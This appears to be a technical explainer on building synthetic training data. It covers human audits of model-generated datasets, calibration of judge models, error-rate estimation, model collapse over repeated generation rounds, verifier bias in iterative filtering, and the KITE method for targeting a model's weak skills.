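Human verdicts matched those of the checking programs on 108 of 110 answers. In both mismatches, the program had accepted a wrong answer. The 98% agreement does not measure the share of wrong answers that the programs accept, because that depends on how many of the 110 were wrong. The programs accepted 20% of the wrong answers if there were 10, but less than 4% if there were 55.

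#### ANCHOR

*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated records of an agent operating desktop software. A model checked whether the agent had completed its task, and people then judged 100 of the records without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 87, which gives a 95% interval of 79.0% to 92.2% for the rate of agreement. The paper describes most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases.

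It is somewhat unclear what the 13 mean because Wei and colleagues took their sample "after verification". If the sample contained only accepted records, people considered 13% of them failures. If it also contained rejected ones, some of the 13 were good records that the model had rejected.

#### SynthAVE

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 12,726 product descriptions built at Amazon. Each has a label for whether the text supports a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models, each with three prompts, voted on every label. The researchers accepted the original label when the majority agreed with it. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases and found the original label wrong in about two-thirds of them.

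An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels, 100 from unanimous votes and 300 from split votes. The expert overturned 12, all from split votes, and was unsure about six others. Dividing 12 by 400 gives 3.0%, but unanimous votes made up 41% of the accepted labels and only 25% of the sample. With the correct weights, the error rate among accepted labels is

$$0.408 \times 0\% + 0.592 \times 4.0\% = 2.4\%$$

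For the whole collection it is 2.1%, if the expert was right about every disputed case. People never looked at 86% of the labels.

Scarinci and colleagues give an interval of 1.0% to 3.3% for the final error rate, which is probably too narrow. They assume the error rate for unanimous votes is zero, but finding no errors in 100 examples rules out only rates above about 3%. Errors among the unanimous labels could therefore raise the final error rate by up to about one percentage point.

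About 67% of the disputed labels that experts read were wrong, compared with about 2% of the accepted ones. Having people review the labels models disagree on therefore cleans the data much faster, but it cannot measure how many errors remain in the other 89% of labels, so the researchers also needed the random audit.

#### Different kinds of error

| Collection | Sample | What counted as an error | Rate |
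|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder | 150 tasks | The chosen program is wrong | 12.7% |
| QUEST, objective | 100 tasks | The final answer is wrong | 0% |
| QUEST, objective | 100 tasks | The checking program does not fit the task or scoring guide | 3% |
| QUEST, open-ended | 100 tasks | The report is incorrect, incomplete, badly cited or badly written | 2% |
| ANCHOR | 100 records | The reviewer and the model reach different verdicts | 13% |
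| SynthAVE | 400 accepted labels | The reviewer would change the label | 3.0% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the four methods because they measure different things. A SynthAVE label is a choice among three options about a short text, while an X-Coder program has to be right for every possible input. The QUEST answers had passed a strict check against the scoring guide before people read them. ANCHOR's 13% is a rate of disagreement, and in borderline cases the model may have been right.

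### Calibrating the screening model

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used human reviews to improve a judge model. A generator added short first-person comments to pretraining documents, following a written list of values, and the judge accepted or rejected each comment. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and revised the judge's prompt several times.

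They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The revisions raised it from 0.37 to 0.55, with about 80% of the verdicts matching. At those values, chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement, so the judge was useful but far from a substitute for a person. If the team measured agreement on the same reviews that guided the revisions, the result on new comments is probably lower.

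The researchers then froze the judge and used its rejections to improve the generators' instructions. The judge most often rejected comments that failed to cite a concern the generator had already identified in its analysis. It also rejected comments that merely summarised the document, opened with a stock phrase or used the wrong citation format. A simple rule can catch a wrong format, but the other faults require better instructions.

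The frozen judge also helped to choose the generator. It accepted 95.4% of the comments from the winning model and 93.4% from the runner-up. Since people disagreed with about one in five of the judge's verdicts, the two-point gap could reflect bias in the judge as much as a difference in quality.

#### Estimating the error rate with a judge

Developers might hope to save human effort by measuring a judge's pass rates on a small sample and then letting it assess everything else. If the judge accepts a share q of the examples, with correct-pass rate φ and wrong-pass rate ψ, the share that is really right is

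$$\frac{q - \psi}{\varphi - \psi}$$

Suppose a judge model accepts 70% of the examples. If it accepts 90% of right examples and 20% of wrong ones, then about 71% of the examples are right. If it actually accepts 30% of wrong ones, the figure is about 67%. People therefore have to label enough right and wrong examples to estimate both acceptance rates accurately. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues asked whether this takes less work than checking a random sample directly.

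In a test of 56 pairings of an answering model with a judge model, using the judge usually increased the number of human labels needed. It reduced the number in only six pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The comparison even favoured the judges, because it treated their verdicts as free and unlimited and left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate them.

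Using an accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly everything. Its φ and ψ are then close together, and dividing by their small difference magnifies uncertainty.

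Gao and colleagues used judge models to reduce the number of human labels they needed. They used the verdicts to choose which examples people should read and to make the estimate more precise, and people kept checking examples throughout. For measuring an error rate, this seems better than replacing the reviewers with a judge.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The sample sizes given earlier depend on reviewers noticing every error. If they notice only 70% of the wrong examples, finding no errors in a sample of 299 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%, and showing that it is below 1% takes 427 examples with no errors found. Reviewers can also reject good examples. If they reject 3% of them, perfect data will appear to have a 3% error rate.

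Having two people read the same examples exposes some of these mistakes. In SynthAVE, the first annotator overturned 12 of the 400 labels, and a second, who could not see the first's verdicts, would have overturned 5. Scarinci and colleagues report that the two disagreed on only five labels. These counts cannot all be right, because two people who overturn 12 and 5 labels must disagree on at least seven. By the reported overturn counts, the first annotator's estimate of the label error rate was more than twice the second's.

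Judgments of quality vary much more. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers compared the same pairs of responses, 50 for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons for general helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. When people disagree this often, an "error rate" for summaries depends mostly on who did the reviewing. Developers can write a more specific scoring guide or report the disagreement instead of a single rate.

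Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, especially about a fluent answer. The Self-Instruct reviewer who approved unworkable instructions for tying a shoelace presumably read them without trying them. None of the four audit teams reports how often its reviewers accepted convincing wrong answers, so the error rates they report may be too low by an unknown amount. Developers could estimate how often reviewers miss mistakes by adding examples with planted mistakes to the sample, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers are less likely to be misled if they solve the problem before reading the answer, or if they can run the code.

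#### Tasks that only experts can check

Some tasks are too hard for most reviewers to check, and the few people who can check them have little time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) tested a way to give experts fewer bad mathematical solutions to read while losing few good ones.

In their method, a model first looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A model then examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The researchers set the rejection threshold so that the method discarded at most 5% of the valid solutions.

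The table takes their results for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a set of competition problems and applies them to an invented batch of 1,000 solutions, 50 of which are valid.

| Screening method | Invalid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions left for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among repeated verdicts | 38.4% | 585 |
| Search for errors, then check each one | 70.4% | 281 |
| Same, with extra training for the checking step | 89.6% | 99 |

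Across Nie and colleagues' benchmarks, the two-part method cut the number of invalid solutions that experts had to read by an average of 46% compared with voting, or 57% with the extra training. The gains were smaller on research-level problems, where even the trained version rejected only 62% of the invalid solutions. The researchers also had known answers to help set the threshold. Developers without such answers would have to estimate it from a small set of expert-checked examples.

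The method saves experts' time but does not make them more accurate. Their accuracy might improve if developers also showed them the suspected errors. The same model was much better at telling good from bad when it assessed one suspected error than when it assessed a complete solution, and people may also find the narrower question easier. But reviewers who see a list of suspected errors may overlook errors that are not on it, so they should review the sample used to estimate the error rate without a list.

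### What a fixed budget buys

Developers could spend the money for reviewers on more examples instead, from people or from models. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. They estimated that a pair from people cost $1.30, while a pair written and labelled by models cost 1 cent for helpfulness or 2 cents for summaries. For $1,000, developers could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs on helpfulness.

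At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. Human data had little effect until far more was spent. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries. Small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples and took about 6,000 to recover.

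With Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data gave win rates of 52 to 56%, lower than the 59% for human data alone and the 72% for synthetic data alone. A language model judged these comparisons, and it may have favoured text written by other models. It agreed with the two human annotators on 66 to 78% of a small sample.

The study did not test spending on review, so its lessons for review are indirect. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data, not the quantity, limited performance. If they are right, a developer who has spent $400 on synthetic examples will gain little from another 40,000, and could spend the next $400 on checking the existing ones. The poor results from mixing do not count against this, because reviewers filter the synthetic examples rather than add their own.

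Reviewing 300 examples at $1.30 each would cost about $400 and, if all of them are right, would be enough to certify an error rate below 1%. But $1.30 is the price of a quick judgment by a crowdworker. Some tasks in QUEST took an expert an hour. If an expert charges $50 an hour, reviewing 300 such tasks would cost $15,000. Reviewing 59 would cost about $3,000 and could at best show that the error rate is below 5%.

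Even a small sample can be worth reviewing if it reveals a fault that a program can then find in the rest of the collection. Wu and colleagues discovered that they needed a rule against empty test outputs by reading 150 tasks. At the rate they measured, that rule would remove about 24,000 faulty tasks from a collection of 200,000.

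## What happens when the cycle is repeated

After training the policy model on the filtered data, developers can have the improved model write new tasks and repeat the process. Further rounds can correct more mistakes, but they also carry over any distortions from earlier rounds. The data may lose variety, and the policy model may come to share the screening model's mistakes.

### Why each round narrows the data

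1. The model writes its likeliest tasks most often. It has no memory of earlier batches, so it keeps returning to the same ideas. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes this repetition within a single long run, before any retraining.
2. Chance removes rare tasks. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting it to match the results. If no 2 comes up, the new die can never roll one. Ten rolls miss any given number 16% of the time, so about one of the six numbers disappears in the first round. Similarly, if one in 1,000 of a model's tasks is of a certain kind, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.
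3. The filter passes familiar tasks more often. Suppose 10% of the tasks are unusual, and the filter accepts 70% of those and 90% of the ordinary ones.
4. The next model learns from what is left. If it writes tasks in the same proportions, unusual tasks fall to 3% of the data after five rounds and 0.9% after ten, even though the filter accepts most of them every time.

If a kind of task is missing from one batch, the model is less likely to generate it in the next. Unlike the die, though, the model can still generate it, because it retains what it learned in pretraining.

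### How alike model-written tasks already are

Model-written tasks lack variety even in the first round. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,477 problems from a US maths curriculum with problems that six models wrote for the same 20 units. Calculation problems, like the bread-roll problem, made up 49% of the human-written set and 81% of the model-written set. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems had the student analyse someone's reasoning, for example by explaining why "8 bags" is wrong.

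Asking for 20 varied problems at once reduced the share of calculation problems to 64%, but problems about analysing reasoning remained just as rare. Some of the added variety was superficial. When Tan and colleagues masked names and numbers, 25 to 51% of the gain in wording variety disappeared for the two strongest models. The models saw only a description of each unit, so a prompt with human-written seed tasks might produce more variety.

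Using a larger model may not make the generated text more varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) scored human text at 89 for variety of wording and model-written text at 80, with no significant difference between small and large models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier studies most consistently attribute the lower variety to the training that follows pretraining, which includes instruction tuning.

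### Model collapse, and why old data matter

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on model-written data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight different definitions of the term in 28 papers (*Position*, 2025). These include rising error on real data, the disappearance of rare cases, and the appearance of text unlike anything in the original data.

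Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one well-known experiment, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own output got worse at first, then its error levelled off at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. The experimenters called this collapse because later models produced text that the original never would have, but it would not count under a definition that requires error to grow without limit.

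Much depends on what happens to the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every round with adding to it. They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from several features. Each new model learns from the previous models' predictions plus fresh random noise, with no filter. If E₁ is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is

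$$E_{\text{replace}} = E_1 \times n, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = E_1 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < E_1 \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

If each round's data replaces the previous data, each round's noise adds fully to the existing error. If the data accumulates instead, round i supplies only 1/i of it, so that round's noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error then never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first model's. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended this limit to a wider range of statistical models.

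| Round | Replace the data | Replace the data, but generate more each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that even with a larger dataset, error grows slowly but without limit if the developers throw away the original data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error rose over the rounds when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

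Even when error stays bounded, variety can be lost. When a model that generates pictures of faces was trained on accumulated data, it preserved major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Looking at the field as a whole, Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, because those predictions depend on developers deleting old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

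Self-Instruct draws most of the examples in every prompt from its seed tasks, so these tasks continue to influence new ones even when they make up a tiny part of the pool.

### Fifteen rounds of tasks built on tasks

The task pool can narrow even if nobody retrains the model that writes the tasks. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) started from 639 tasks that an agent performs on a computer's command line. In each round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lengthened the reference solution to an accepted task, then updated the tests and instructions to match. A program ran the new solution against the tests, and accepted tasks became the starting points for the next round. To preserve variety, the researchers limited how many starting points could share an ancestor, a category or a type of rewrite.

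Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each. Some measures of variety barely changed, while others fell:

| Measure | Early value | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks per 1,000 attempts | 552 (round 1) | 530 |
| Effective number of subject areas | 11.2 (seed tasks) | 11.1 |
| Typical similarity to the nearest other task | 0.22 (round 1) | 0.46 |
| Original seed tasks with surviving descendants | 363 (round 1) | 218 |

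The effective number of subject areas gives little weight to rare ones. Machine learning made up 0.3% of the seed tasks and virtualization 0.2%, and neither appeared in round 15. Developers who want to keep rare subjects therefore have to count them separately.

Training Qwen3.5-27B on its own successful attempts at tasks from three rounds raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 41.2% to 47.9%. But the tasks became very hard in later rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of a sample from round 1 within four attempts, compared with 2.5% of a sample from round 15. Tasks that no model solves provide no successful attempts to train on.

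Variety can also increase when developers aim for it directly. In *Formal Disco* (2026), a system that writes programs with formal proofs steered generation towards an even spread of chosen features, and variety in those features generally rose from round to round. *DIVE* (2026) reports that the average number of different tools needed per task rose from 1.89 to 3.15 over three rounds. These results cover only the features the researchers chose to measure, and in the maths problems one kind of variety grew while another stayed flat.

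### How the screening model's beliefs take over

A filter adds information from outside the policy model, so it can do more than limit the damage. Yi and colleagues analysed repeated filtering in a linear model, where the truth is a set of numbers θ\* and each data point is

$$y = x^\top \theta^* + \xi$$

Here x describes the input and ξ is random noise. The screening model, or verifier, has its own estimate θ_c of the right numbers. It accepts a generated point if y is close enough to the value θ_c predicts. The next model learns only from accepted points.

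In the simplest case, the model estimates a single number. Suppose the true value is 10, but a few noisy measurements averaged 8.5. The model generates many values around 8.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier accepts those between 8 and 14, and their average becomes the new estimate. With unlimited samples, repeating this cycle gives the following estimates.

| Round | Estimate | Error |
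|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 9.77 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 10.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 10.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 10.89 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 11.00 | 1.00 |

The first round removes most of the error, but the estimate then passes the true value and settles at 11, the middle of the range the verifier accepts. The verifier always accepts the true value, but its range isn't centred on that value, so repeating the cycle leaves the model with an error.

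The early gain comes from lower variance. Two starting estimates 3 apart end up 1.5 apart after one round, so luck in the original data matters less. If the original measurements had averaged 11.5, the first round would have moved the estimate to 11.27. The verifier's bias also affects the estimate from the first round, but it takes several rounds to dominate.

For the full linear model, Yi and colleagues proved a limit on how far the model can stay from the verifier's belief. If Dₖ is the average squared distance between the model's numbers and θ_c after k rounds, then

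$$D_k \le \rho^2 D_{k-1} + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

where ρ is a constant below 1, p is the number of parameters, σ² is the variance of the noise and nₖ is the number of accepted examples per parameter in round k. Each round shrinks the distance left by the one before and adds some noise, which vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. In that case the model converges to θ_c, whatever it believed at first. A stricter verifier with the same θ_c gets it there faster.

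If θ_c equals the true value, repeating the cycle keeps improving the model. If θ_c is slightly wrong, the model usually improves at first, then stalls or gets worse. If it is badly wrong, the model can end up worse than it began. A one-sided filter gives the estimate no value to converge to. If the verifier rejected values below 8 but accepted all higher ones, the estimate would drift upwards without limit. Similarly, a screening model that penalises short answers but never long ones could make answers keep getting longer.

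In this analysis, each model learns only from the latest round of accepted data. Keeping human-written data in the training set should weaken the pull towards θ_c, although its share shrinks as generated data accumulate.

#### Digit images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network that had learned from 60,000 real pictures to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, it kept the most realistic 10% of the new images of each digit, and the generator trained on those.

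The images deteriorated badly without the verifier but became sharp with it. Their FID, a measure of distance from real images, fell to 21.17 with the verifier, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images improved the generator less or made it worse.

In a related 50-round run, a different measure, based on how well the generator could account for real images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111 (lower is better), compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real data. FID kept improving while this measure got worse. The verifier rewarded realistic images but did nothing to preserve variety, so whether the later rounds seemed to help depended on the measure.

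The researchers extended the news-summary experiment of Feng and colleagues to 15 rounds, using SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. In each round, they selected the eighth of the model's summaries with the most word overlap with human-written ones and used them as the next training set. The model's scores rose and then levelled off, while scores without filtering fluctuated around the starting point. This shows that good selection can help repeatedly, but a screening model without reference summaries would select less accurately.

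#### When the policy model catches up

The digit generator improved because the verifier was trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator started with. When the generator also started with all 60,000, filtering no longer improved its FID but still prevented collapse.

A policy model reaches a similar point when the screening model accepts most of its remaining mistakes. Suppose 54% of the policy model's first examples are correct, 44% contain mistakes that the screening model accepts 20% of the time, and 2% contain mistakes that it always accepts. Suppose also that the screening model accepts 90% of correct examples, and that each new policy model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

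| After round | Right | Mistakes usually caught | Mistakes never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Between rounds 4 and 10, the share of correct examples falls by four percentage points, but the share that the screening model accepts rises from 90.4% to 91.0%. Developers who relied on the acceptance rate would think the model was still improving.

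Real models may drift less. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Roe and others in which a model's traits mostly stabilised, rather than grew stronger, when it trained repeatedly on its own output. But even a model that does not decline will stop improving without new information, which could come from a stronger screening model, source documents, program tests or people.

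### KITE: practising weak skills

Average scores can hide opposite changes in different skills. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic maths problems and estimated its mastery of individual skills before and after. Some already strong skills, such as handling data and money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got worse. The researchers call this polarisation of competence. A likely cause is that a model left to choose its own tasks mostly writes ones it can already do.

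Their method, KITE, tries to counter this. Each round has five steps.

1. A language model tags every problem in the training set with the skills it requires. DINA, a statistical model from educational testing, then estimates which skills the policy model has mastered. It assumes a 90% chance of solving a problem if the policy model has mastered every required skill, and 10% otherwise. A model that solves plain division problems but fails those that also require rounding up would get a low estimate for rounding.
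2. The policy model writes 2,000 problems aimed at its weak skills. To encourage less predictable wording, a program multiplies each possible token's probability by its rank to the power 0.75. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the new figures are about 55%, 27% and 18%.
3. The policy model answers each problem ten times. A program measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers the model considers likely. It drops the least and most uncertain fifths of the problems, and 500 of the rest go forward.
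4. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checks an answer to each selected problem. It tidies correct answers and replaces wrong ones.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the starting model on the original human-written data and all the synthetic examples so far.

The uncertainty score in step 3 is

$$U = -\log \operatorname{tr}(A^2)$$

where A is a table of the weighted similarities between the ten answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. If all the answers mean the same, U is 0. If they form two equally weighted, unrelated groups, U is log 2. Middling scores should indicate problems that the model can nearly solve. But a model that answers "8 bags" ten times also scores 0, so step 3 would probably discard the bread-roll problem before gpt-5-mini could correct it.

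#### Results

The table shows average accuracy on four tests of maths, science and reasoning after five rounds. The human-data models trained only on the original human-written examples, while the Self-Instruct and KITE models also trained on synthetic ones.

| Model | Start | Self-Instruct | Human data | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.45 | 71.92 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.04 | 60.70 | 61.52 |
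| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 46.70 | 47.48 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 43.90 | 44.55 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 57.56 | 58.45 | 59.19 |

For all five models, adding Self-Instruct examples to the human data gave lower scores than the human data alone, even though gpt-5-mini had checked the answers. KITE's gains over the human data were small, at 0.7 to 1.0 points. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct solved nine more of the 500 competition maths problems after KITE than at the start. Luo and colleagues consider the improvement most reliable on school maths and do not claim a significant one on the science test GPQA. The best evidence for KITE is that it had the highest average for every model.

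Targeting the model's weak skills seems to matter most. Without that step, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.2 instead of 45.2, slightly below its starting score. Replacing the uncertainty score with one based on individual tokens lowered the average to 43.9. When training continued to nine rounds with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores kept rising, but by less each round.

It is less clear that KITE reverses the polarisation, because the researchers did not repeat the skill diagnosis after using KITE. The diagnosis is also approximate, since no expert checked the skill tags.

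#### How much came from the checker

KITE is partly distillation because gpt-5-mini replaces wrong answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that distillation cannot explain KITE's advantage because the other synthetic methods used the same checker and some still did worse than human data.

That argument shows that the checker alone was not enough, but some methods may still have learned more from it than others. KITE selects problems where the policy model gives conflicting answers, and the model is probably wrong more often on those than on ordinary Self-Instruct problems. If so, gpt-5-mini replaced more answers for KITE and contributed more new knowledge. Rerunning the comparison with a checker that could only accept or reject answers would show how much of the gain remains without those replacements.
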